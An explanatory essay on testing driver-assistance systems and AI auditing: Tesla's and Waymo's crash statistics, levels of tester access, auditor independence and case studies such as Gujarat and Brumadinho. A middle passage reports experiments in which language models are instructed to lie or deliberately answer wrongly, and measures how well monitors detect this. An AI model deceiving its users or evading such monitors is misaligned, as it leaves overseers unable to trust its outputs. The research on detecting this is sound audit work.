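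But Reuters found that for its own cars Tesla had counted crashes in which an airbag went off, while for the national average it had counted crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Tow-away crashes are much more common, since a car with a bent wheel may need towing even if its airbags never went off. When Marco Benedetti, a former government statistician at the University of Michigan, recalculated the ratio for Reuters using airbag crashes for both, it fell from ten to about three.

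Tesla defends the choice by saying that, of three government databases, the one on tow-away crashes came closest to its own definition of a major collision. That may be true of the databases as a whole, but this one also records whether airbags went off, so Tesla could have used the matching figure.

Benedetti warned that even the corrected ratio does not mean FSD is three times safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8. Newer cars of most brands have automatic emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes, so part of the difference would remain if every Tesla driver switched FSD off. The older figures also included Autopilot, which people use mainly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures in November 2025 and lowered its claim to seven times, but still compared crashes that deployed airbags with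 crashes that required a tow truck.

Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within the five seconds before it, whereas American reporting rules use 30 seconds. Tesla's window is meant to allow for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take over. That is sensible, but five seconds may not be enough. In Boeing's simulator, a professional test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault. Tesla's data may also omit very severe crashes. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous-vehicle safety, knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla says it received no data because the car was too badly damaged.

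At least one error makes Tesla's cars look worse by comparison. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so the national average crash rate is too low, whereas a Tesla's sensors record crashes whether or not anyone reports them. Tesla points this out itself. The effect is probably small for crashes severe enough to set off an airbag.

### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Comparing cars of the same make removes several of these problems. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, did this with Tesla's own highway figures. Teslas with FSD on travelled 8.9 million miles per major collision, about 1.8 times the 5 million miles for manually driven Teslas with modern safety features.

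Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval, gives more detailed figures on major collisions per million miles in North America in 2025.

| Type of road | FSD Supervised | Manual, with active safety features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial road | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector road | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

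Across all roads, manual drivers had 2.5 times as many collisions per mile as FSD. But FSD drove 63% of its miles on highways, and manual drivers only 46%. If manual drivers had used the same mix of roads as FSD, their collision rate would have been about twice FSD's.

The European figures need the same correction. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that between April and August 2026, customers in five countries had 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres with FSD Supervised, while Tesla's manual drivers had 627 in 1,296 million. Tesla's headline figure was 4.1 times fewer collisions per kilometre, down from 5.2 in July, when the system had covered less distance. Adjusted for the mix of motorways and other roads, the ratio is about 3.4. With only 12 collisions, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 6.5.

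Even within one type of road, drivers choose when to use the system. They tend to switch it off when the traffic becomes complicated, and it can switch itself off when the sun blinds a camera. As an invented example, suppose there are 0.2 collisions per million kilometres in easy conditions and 1.0 in hard ones, whether or not FSD is on. If 5% of FSD kilometres and 30% of manual kilometres are hard, the overall rates are 0.24 with FSD and 0.44 without it. FSD would then look 1.8 times safer than manual driving even though it had no effect.

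Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the real difference is that large. According to the dossier, the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and its results are associations that do not prove a causal effect. Tesla also restricted the FSD group to cars with its Hardware 4 computer but mentioned no such limit for the manual group, which may therefore include older cars.

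Koopman thought one could "conclude nothing useful" about FSD's practical safety from the report Tesla published in November 2025. The later tables are a little more informative. They make a tenfold benefit very unlikely, because even a comparison that probably favours FSD gives a factor of about two. They also show a gap that sceptics have to explain, though easy kilometres might account for all or only part of it. To find out, an analyst would need records of the weather, the traffic and the moment of every handover for each trip, which only Tesla has.

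Critics can also misread such data. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, in the newsletter Motorhead (2026), reports a sharp rise in airbag crashes away from highways among Teslas using driver assistance from January to September 2026. But it also reports that the share of FSD miles driven away from highways had risen from 36% to 42% within a year. We should expect more crashes per mile when a system moves into harder traffic, even if the software has become no worse. The headline's comparison with human drivers would need a human crash rate on the same roads.

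### What Waymo publishes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has an easier task because its cars have no driver to prevent the software's crashes or take over in difficult conditions. Its crash rate therefore describes the system itself. Waymo does choose where its cars operate, so it compares them with human drivers in the same cities and adjusts for the types of road. It also compares crashes of the same type, such as those in which an airbag deploys. It claims 79% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, which makes the human rate 4.8 times Waymo's.

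Waymo's downloadable data include the miles driven in each city and reference numbers that link its crashes to reports at the federal regulator. Outsiders can use them to recalculate the 79%, look up individual crashes or try a different human benchmark. Waymo also publishes its methods in peer-reviewed journals with outside researchers. This is not third-party testing, because Waymo's staff still do much of the analysis and readers have to trust its mileage figures. But someone would probably soon find an error like Tesla's mixture of airbags and tow trucks, because anyone can check the calculations.

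Outsiders cannot check Tesla's figures in this way. The US regulator does not require companies to report mileage, and a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) complains that Tesla routinely has details of its crash reports blacked out. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, Dudley Curtis of the road-safety group ETSC suggests that Tesla give the data to a university and let a qualified researcher verify it.

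## What does a tester need to see, and how much difference does access make?

If a university received Tesla's crash data, as Dudley Curtis suggests, it could check how often the cars crash. Its researchers would need other material to find out why a car failed to brake for someone. Testers usually sort that material by how far it lets them look inside the system, using the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to machine learning and adds a fourth, outside-the-box access.

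### One missed pedestrian

Suppose a car with driver assistance fails to brake at dusk for a man carrying a large cardboard box across the road.

With black-box access, a tester can only supply inputs and observe outputs. On a track, the input is a dummy with a box and the output is whether the car brakes. She can repeat the run without the box, with a smaller box or in full daylight. If the car stops every time except when the dummy carries the large box at dusk, she knows what triggers the failure. But she can't tell which part of the system failed. The camera model may have missed the dummy, or it may have recognised the dummy while the planning software wrongly predicted that it would wait at the kerb. She also doesn't know whether an open umbrella would have the same effect until she tests one.

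Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as confidence scores. Suppose the camera model gives each possible pedestrian a score between 0 and 1, and the car brakes if the score exceeds 0.5. The man with the box scores 0.4, so the camera model is at least part of the problem. Scores also make each expensive track run more informative, even when the car passes. If the dummy scores 0.95 without a box and 0.55 with a small one, the second score was only just high enough, which a record of passes and failures would not show. However, a high score can be wrong, and a person the model misses completely has no score. If a single network turns camera pictures directly into steering and braking, it may not produce a pedestrian score for anyone.

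White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers its inner layers compute for a particular picture. The tester can check whether the early layers distinguish the man from the background but the later ones don't. She can also search for failures systematically. She uses the weights to calculate how a small change to each colour value in the picture would affect the man's score, alters the picture in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats. A picture of 1,280 by 960 pixels has about 3.7 million colour values. She can work out the effect of changing each one in a single calculation, whereas a black-box tester who changed them one at a time would need about 3.7 million queries for each step. There are quicker black-box methods, but Casper and colleagues regard many of them as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones.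 Some of the failures she finds this way will be irrelevant to road safety, because they depend on tiny pixel changes that wouldn't occur on a real road. She also can't learn from the weights how often people carry boxes across roads, or whether the driver would have braked in time.

Outside-the-box access means access to material about the system, such as training data, source code, documents, logs and the manufacturer's own test results. The tester might discover that only 40 of two million training pictures of pedestrians show someone with a large load, or that labellers marked several of those 40 as "object". An internal report might show that the company already knew about the problem. Testers who have such reports can also spend their time on tests that the company didn't run. But none of this shows how the car behaves. Forty pictures may have been enough. To confirm that they were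 too few, someone would have to add more and retrain the model, which usually only the manufacturer can do.

Papers define white-box and grey-box access differently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as grey-box, along with limited access to activations. A test report should therefore list what the tester received, because the label "grey-box" alone is hard to interpret.

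In practice, access depends largely on who the tester is. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, a company's own teams typically have white-box access and trusted third parties grey-box access. Regulators have either white-box or grey-box access, and outside researchers have only black-box access.

### Can internal values reveal a missed road user?

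Two experiments from 2026 closely resemble the example of the man with the box. In both, researchers took a detector, a model that finds road users in sensor data, and trained a small second model, the monitor, to predict when the detector had missed someone. They used the AUROC to measure how well the monitor separated pictures with a missed road user from the rest. As with Epic's sepsis model, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

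Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, used scans from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. In 918 of the 6,019 scans in their test set, the detector missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car.

| What the monitor could read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The detector's highest confidence score | 0.436 |
| Activations from one scan | 0.686 |
| Activations from four scans over 1.5 seconds | 0.704 |

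The confidence score did worse than guessing, probably because busy scenes contain both more people to miss and more objects that the detector recognises with high confidence. Reversing the score would still give only 0.564. Activations were clearly better, but far from reliable. When set to catch 95% of the scans with a missed road user, the best monitor also raised a false alarm on 76% of the scans without one. At that setting, a tester would have to look at about 4,700 of the 6,000 scans. To find half of the failures, she would need to look at about 1,700 scans, and 27% of those would contain a failure, compared with 15% of all scans. The monitor can therefore help a tester decide where to look first, but it can't show that a detector is safe.

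The single highest score is a crude summary. Confidence scores did better when Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a monitor on them for camera images. They compared it with monitors that read the detector's last inner layer or several layers, using two detectors (DETR and Faster R-CNN) and two public sets of driving images (KITTI and BDD100K).

| Detector and pictures | Confidence scores | Last layer | Several layers |
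|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Reading several layers helped considerably with KITTI but hardly at all with BDD100K, which is larger and has more varied weather and light. That is discouraging, since a car on public roads meets at least as much variety. The most useful layers also differed. In the LiDAR experiment, they were the early and middle ones. The monitor for camera pictures ignored the earliest layers and relied mostly on middle layers for KITTI and later ones for BDD100K. A rule that entitled testers to one particular layer could easily specify the wrong one.

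Keser and Knoll also traced some apparent false alarms to vehicles or bicycles that were missing from the human labels. A tester who receives a manufacturer's labelled pictures should therefore check the labels before using them to grade the model.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough. Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can prove that failures exist but not that there are none. The upper bounds on crash rates in the previous section depend on such assumptions, for instance that future driving will resemble the kilometres already driven. Black-box testers also can't examine a system's components separately. And developers can prepare for test cases they know, as carmakers can for published tests.

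Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any audit needs at least black-box access, mainly because it provides evidence of how the actual system would behave in practice. Audits may often need more than this, but the argument applies especially well to cars. A braking trial tests the camera, model, planning software and brakes together, so a tester would learn more about stopping distances from the car than from the model's weights alone.

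The case for white-box access is stronger for finding failures than for proving their absence. Such proof would require understanding how a large model computes its outputs, and Casper and colleagues concede that researchers can't yet scale that kind of analysis to large models. Some white-box methods also matter less for cars. For example, testers fine-tune a language model to see whether they can recover dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to suppress, but a driving model contains little knowledge of that kind.

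Casper and colleagues also criticise Google for telling EU lawmakers in 2021, without evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Google had a point about source code, but its argument doesn't extend to weights or training data.

The papers on access are less independent of one another than their number might imply, because some share authors. Stephen Casper also co-wrote Charnock's paper and *Frontier AI Auditing*, both of which call for deeper access. Sarah Cen, who defended black-box access as the minimum in 2024, later helped measure the value of further access.

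### What more access, data and computing power are worth

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated three kinds of audit. In each, they trained an "auditing model" to do the tester's job. They varied how much of the tested model the auditing model could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which they used to measure computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

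| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three inner layers | Prediction, raw score, three inner layers | Reply text, word probabilities, six inner layers |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
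| Size of the auditing model, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

**Fairness.** The auditing model had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing model was large enough to use them. A larger auditing model reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, which a black-box tester already sees. The same applies to comparing how often a car fails to detect children with how often it fails to detect adults. For that comparison, a tester should probably ask for more track time before asking for the weights.

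In **manipulation**, a dishonest developer receives a query but returns the model's answer to a different input. For example, a tester might send a manufacturer's server a picture of the man with the box and get back the result for an empty road. Goyal and colleagues made this hard to notice by choosing a similar input that the classifier put in the opposite class, with a raw score of about the same strength.

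When the auditing model saw only predictions, its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance, no matter how many queries it had. A bare "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last inner layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of it that later layers have lost.

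Even with these gains, the average AUROC is only about 0.69. That average includes trials with a single query per model, where detection was close to guessing at every level of access, so a tester with more data would do better. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more queries helped little. The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers picked substitutes without matching the raw scores, those scores were enough for almost perfect detection. They did not test a developer who also fabricates the inner layers.

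This problem arises when a tester has to rely on results from the manufacturer's computers, not when she is on a track and can see for herself whether the car brakes. The check also wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, whose cars gave genuine readings in the laboratory but behaved differently on the road.

The test for lies used four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Each was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then asked whether a simple statement was true. The auditing model was given the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

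With 3,000 transcripts, the auditing model reached an average AUROC of 0.86 from the reply text alone and 0.90 when it also had the probabilities that the tested model had assigned to its words. With access to the inner layer nearest the output, it reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less, and using an auditing model 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

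So a little access was worth more than 30 times as much data, at least on average. The individual models differed widely.

| Language model | 3,000 transcripts, no inner layer | 100 transcripts, one inner layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The advantage of access comes mainly from Qwen. Without Qwen, the averages would be almost equal, and for Mistral, the additional data helped more than access did. This comparison alone is weak evidence that access generally helps more than additional data.

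The results also depended heavily on the kind of lie. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the auditing model's AUROC was 0.99 for the kind it had learned from but averaged 0.67 for new kinds. In one new kind, the language model answered a multiple-choice question wrongly because the user had announced a harmful purpose. The auditing model did no better than guessing at recognising this kind on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). When it could read inner layers, learning from more transcripts of the original kind made it slightly worse, on average, at recognising new kinds. It may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself.

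### What this can tell us about cars

The small classifiers in these experiments received five numbers and gave a yes-or-no answer. A driving system receives a continuous stream of camera images, and each of its decisions changes the images that follow. There is no reason to expect the same AUROC values for a driving system, or to expect a given level of access to substitute for the same amount of data.

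The reasoning behind the results should carry over better. When a safety question concerns an average of visible outputs, such as how often a car brakes too late, more test runs are likely to help more than access to the system's internals. When the tester doubts that the evidence is genuine, repeating the same queries may not help. The poor results on new kinds of lie are also a warning that distribution shift can affect a tester's monitor as well as the driving system, so she would have to check the monitor separately under new conditions.

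Goyal and colleagues did not test access to training data, weights or internal documents, so their results don't show how much outside-the-box access helps, although it may matter most for driver assistance. In the Boeing case, the most important evidence the FAA lacked was the result of a simulator trial, which no analysis of the flight software would have revealed.

Experiments on a single model also don't cover failures between components, such as when a planner misreads the output of a working camera model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents about audits of connected AI systems and found only three on transport. It also cites an earlier finding that 57.3% of the measures for responsible AI assess the model and 3% assess the full system. Aviation certification is stricter and requires tests of the whole system for faults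 that arise at that level. By that standard, a tester of Level 2 assistance needs the complete car and a realistic driver, whatever else the manufacturer provides.

### Linking access to confidence

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on an audit. They designed the levels for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and they exclude Waymo's cars, which are not general-purpose. Grading audits this way would still be useful for cars.

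| Level | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, a few internal documents | Obvious failures of safeguards, dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate: at least several months | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Negligence, selective use of favourable results | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
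| 3, high: several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for a Level 1 audit, $1 million or more for Level 2 and several million dollars a year for Levels 3 and 4. In January 2026 they recommended Level 1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier models and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They did not consider Levels 3 and 4 feasible yet. They class Level 1 as black-box access, but it includes some of the model's internal probabilities, so Casper and colleagues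 would call it grey-box.

In a car audit at Level 1, the tester might conclude: "In three weeks on the track, we found no case in which the car failed to brake for a pedestrian." At Level 2, she could add that she had repeated a sample of the manufacturer's simulations and got the same results, that the company had followed its own rules before releasing the software, and that the version she tested was the one in customers' cars. These additions help readers judge how far to trust the manufacturer's trials, which her Level 1 conclusion doesn't cover. She could not justifiably claim at either level that the company was hiding nothing.

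The levels are based on their authors' judgement and on practice in other industries. Nobody has measured how often audits at each level reach the wrong conclusion. More access also doesn't always make a tester better able to expose deception. The engineers from West Virginia who tested Volkswagen's diesel cars had less access than a Level 1 auditor, yet their measurements led to the discovery of a fraud that, according to the table, even a Level 2 audit might miss.

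A single level of access for a whole audit would also suit driver assistance poorly, because different claims require different access. A tester can check on a track, without the manufacturer's help, that a car stops for a dummy at 60 km/h. But to confirm that the manufacturer investigated every reported failure to brake, she needs the reports, even if she has complete access to the model's weights.

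## Who chooses, pays and checks the testers?

In most third-party testing, the manufacturer chooses the tester and negotiates and pays the fee. A tester who wants to be hired again may write a more favorable conclusion than the evidence supports, even if she received every crash report she asked for. She still meets ISO/IEC's definition of independent, but she may not be impartial.

Manufacturers that choose their own testers can reward leniency without paying a bribe. Suppose a carmaker knows that one of three laboratories failed a competitor's braking system last year after two extra weeks of trials. It will probably hire one of the other two. After a few decisions like that, the strict laboratory has lost business, although nobody asked anyone to lie. Economists call this way of choosing a tester auditor shopping.

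Reputation has the opposite effect, since a certificate from a laboratory that passes everything is worth little. Which effect is stronger is hard to measure, because usually nobody knows what an honest report would have contained. Credit ratings are a well-known example. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues point out in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2012) that 80% of the loan packages Standard & Poor's gave its top rating in 2005 to 2007 had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009. Companies that issue such securities typically pay for the rating. But the financial crisis could also have surprised an agency with no financial reason to be lenient, so the figure alone is weak evidence that payment biased the ratings.

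### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The same economists studied a market where they could measure actual pollution. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gas, and reported to the state regulator.

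The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who reported falsely could lose the certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some samples.

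*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a later report by Duflo and colleagues, describes how they changed the audit system for 233 of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $960) from a central pool. Engineers from independent institutions repeated the readings after a random 20% of visits, typically within a week and without warning. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, and the engineers also repeated a sample of those auditors' readings.

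| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Organic pollution in waste water after the experiment | About 300 mg/l | About 150 mg/l |
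| Particulates in boiler chimneys after the experiment (limit: 150 ppm) | Over 250 ppm | Under 200 ppm |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network behind the study, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% did. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately for the plants assigned to them by lot, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new scheme.

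The plants also cut their emissions. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports an average fall of 28%, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for such plants and did use them. In the year before the experiment, almost 10% of plants had their water or electricity cut off for a time. If the regulator had never punished anyone, honest reports would have given the plants little reason to change.

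Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks, or how much the central pool would achieve without random assignment. They found signs that the accuracy bonus helped separately, but they did not randomise that comparison.

J-PAL considers it "reasonable to assume" that adapted versions would work in other audit markets, but the 2012 paper warned that the findings might not apply to other countries or sectors. I think that warning is justified for driver assistance.

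A pollution reading is a single number that someone else can measure again a few days later, whereas much of a report on driver assistance consists of judgements, such as whether the company investigated its crashes properly. The researchers also expected less false reporting at Gujarat's largest plants, whose auditors are mostly engineering colleges with a reputation to protect. The TÜV companies are also large and well known, so Gujarat's 29% can't be used to predict their rate, although two of them have ended up in court over certificates.

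### PIP's breast implants

Between 2001 and 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold about a million breast implants containing cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for use in the body. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, had certified that PIP's implants met the safety rules. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports TÜV Rheinland's position that it was required to inspect only the manufacturing process, not the implants. In ISO/IEC's terms, it had audited the company but had not tested the product.

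The EU's Court of Justice largely accepted this description of the job in 2017. Notified bodies did not have to inspect the quality of the products and could rely on the manufacturer's data, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). The judges added that a notified body must act once it has evidence that a device may not comply. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, reads the judgment as clarifying that role rather than deciding whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

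French appeal judges in Aix-en-Provence later held, in February 2021, that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made (quoted in DW's *PIP breast implants*, 2021). Finding the discrepancy would have required no chemical tests, because a company that buys enough approved gel for 2,000 implants and makes 10,000 must be filling the rest with something else. An auditor of driver assistance could make a similar check by comparing the number of crashes in a carmaker's files with the number of replacement airbags it has supplied.

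TÜV Rheinland has called the fraud undetectable, and courts have disagreed about whether it is liable. A French court found the company liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the French Supreme Court reopened the case in 2018. A court in Aix then ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate more than 13,000 women. In May 2021, a Paris court also ruled for many of the women but rejected claims over implants received before 2006 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*). In a ruling reported in January 2024, a court awarded over €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs and found that the discrepancy dated back to 2002 (Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast* (2024)). TÜV Rheinland's lawyer recommended an appeal.

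The courts faulted the company's checks, but that doesn't show that it went easy on PIP to keep a client. An auditor chosen at random would also have missed the fraud if she had thought checking the order books wasn't part of her job.

### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam collapsed at an iron-ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil. The mud killed 270 people and two unborn babies. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, working for the mine's operator, Vale, had certified that the dam was stable.

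About 1,500 claimants are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for some €600 million. They argue that without the certificate, communities would have evacuated and workers would have stayed out of the mine. According to Knauth's *Unfall* (2026), their lawyer says expert reports show that Brazilian employees had doubts about the dam and gave a presentation to a German engineer, and that the decision to certify followed immediately afterwards. TÜV SÜD denies responsibility and says its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. At a hearing in 2021, its lawyers said the dam probably collapsed because of drilling and blasting that day, for which Vale was responsible (AP (2021)).

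The Munich court has not yet decided the case. It began hearing engineers as witnesses on 2 December 2026 and plans to hear a technical expert as well. It will apply Brazilian law, according to the claimants' lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). In Brazil, a criminal trial of employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD opened in February 2026. ECCHR, a human-rights group that supports the criminal complaint in Germany, reports in its statement *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* that Munich prosecutors have investigated a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019, have not decided whether to bring charges, and have until January 2029 to bring them.

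At Brumadinho, TÜV SÜD had to judge the dam itself, so it can't argue, as TÜV Rheinland did, that judging the product was outside its job. If the claimants are right, the engineers already had the evidence they needed, and more data would not have changed the outcome, but a certifier with no interest in Vale's next contract might have refused to sign. Replacing the certifier would have made no difference if TÜV SÜD is right, and the fault lies with the mine's operation or the legal standard.

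### Taking the choice away from the manufacturer

India has begun to apply the Gujarat results nationally. August 2025 rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of environmental auditors and forbid them to audit their own earlier work. But the rules still mention audits that a project's owner assigns, and they leave the fees to later guidelines. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* attributes the research's effect partly to agreement in Gujarat, even among industry and the auditors, that the old system didn't work. A similar reform will be harder to introduce where companies are content with their testers.

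Random assignment also needs enough competent testers. If only three laboratories in a country can assess a driving model, a carmaker will soon know all of them. A laboratory needs weeks to learn an unfamiliar system, so drawing a new laboratory every three years may be more sensible than doing so every year. Assigning laboratories at random within Germany would achieve little if the carmaker could apply for approval in another EU country instead.

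With a central pool, manufacturers still pay for testing, for example through a fixed charge per car model, but they don't choose which tester receives the money. The pool's managers must set the testers' fee high enough to cover honest work. A tester paid a flat fee can still skip half the trials and keep the money saved, a problem that the re-checks in Gujarat dealt with.

### Checking the testers' work

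Re-checking a random fifth of all visits deters cheating, especially repeated cheating. If an auditor falsifies k reports, the probability that at least one of them is re-checked is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 20% for one report and 89% for ten.

For driver assistance, a second laboratory could repeat some of the braking trials with the same car and software version. The comparison would need more care than in Gujarat. If a car stops for a dummy in nine runs out of ten, two honest laboratories that each do one run will disagree 18% of the time. A single contradictory result is therefore no reason to accuse anyone. The second laboratory would have to repeat the trial often enough to compare failure rates.

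Accreditors check only a sample of a testing organisation's work, and only at intervals. The regulator had certified Gujarat's auditors, but they still reported falsely, and TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated notified body when it certified PIP. Accreditation is probably good at keeping out incompetent testers but much worse at catching competent ones who ignore problems.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several further safeguards for audits of general-purpose AI models, including a requirement that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. Disclosure takes little effort, but it only warns readers. In Gujarat, the false reports continued even though everyone knew who paid the auditors.

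Another proposal is a cooling-off period before people move between a company and its auditor, in either direction. This would stop an engineer from assessing a system in March and joining its manufacturer in April. But many of the people who understand large driving models work for the companies that build them, so a long waiting period would keep some of them out of testing altogether.

Their most ambitious proposal is a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a tester's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. It is modelled on the American body that has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Duflo and colleagues note that this reform still let companies hire their own auditors, and that lawmakers did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former heads of the securities regulator had supported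 doing so. An oversight body can punish bad audits afterwards, but an auditor hired by the company it audits still has to please that company.

### Public testers

A public authority doesn't need to win clients, so it lacks a private tester's motive for leniency. It may still depend on companies for income, since authorities charge fees, and Tesla has been in dispute with the Dutch authority over fees. It can also struggle to understand what it approves, as the FAA did with MCAS.

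The Gujarat experiment also provides some evidence on public testing. In a separate part of it, the regulator's teams inspected randomly selected plants about 3.1 times a year instead of 1.4. The regulator issued more citations and threatened more closures, but imposed hardly any additional costly penalties. Pollution fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, compared with 0.21 for the better audits. The margin of error for the inspections, from a fall of about 0.26 to a rise of 0.06, includes the audits' effect, so the results don't show that public inspectors are less effective. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections changed little because the threat of punishment was still too remote.

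### Delay, cost and the shortage of experts

Manufacturers often object that third-party testing is slow and expensive, and that too few people can do it. In Gujarat the extra cost per plant was modest, at about $400 a year for proper audits and $180 for the re-checks. The researchers valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per plant, based on what China and Colombia charge polluters. They considered this a rough guess and could not rule out that the reform had no net benefit.

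Testing a driving model is expensive, but a carmaker can spread the cost over many cars. If an assessment cost $1 million, roughly the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a Level 2 audit, it would add $5 to the price of each of 200,000 cars. For a small company that sells 2,000 medical devices, the same assessment would add $500 to each. The cost is therefore a much better reason to help small manufacturers than to exempt large ones.

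Delay is a more serious problem for software. If every update had to wait three weeks for a laboratory, a repair for a known braking fault would arrive three weeks late, and people could be hurt in the meantime. Manufacturers could be allowed to release urgent repairs immediately and have the tester examine them afterwards, while new functions wait for the test result. Manufacturers would then have a reason to label new functions as urgent repairs, so someone else has to decide what qualifies.

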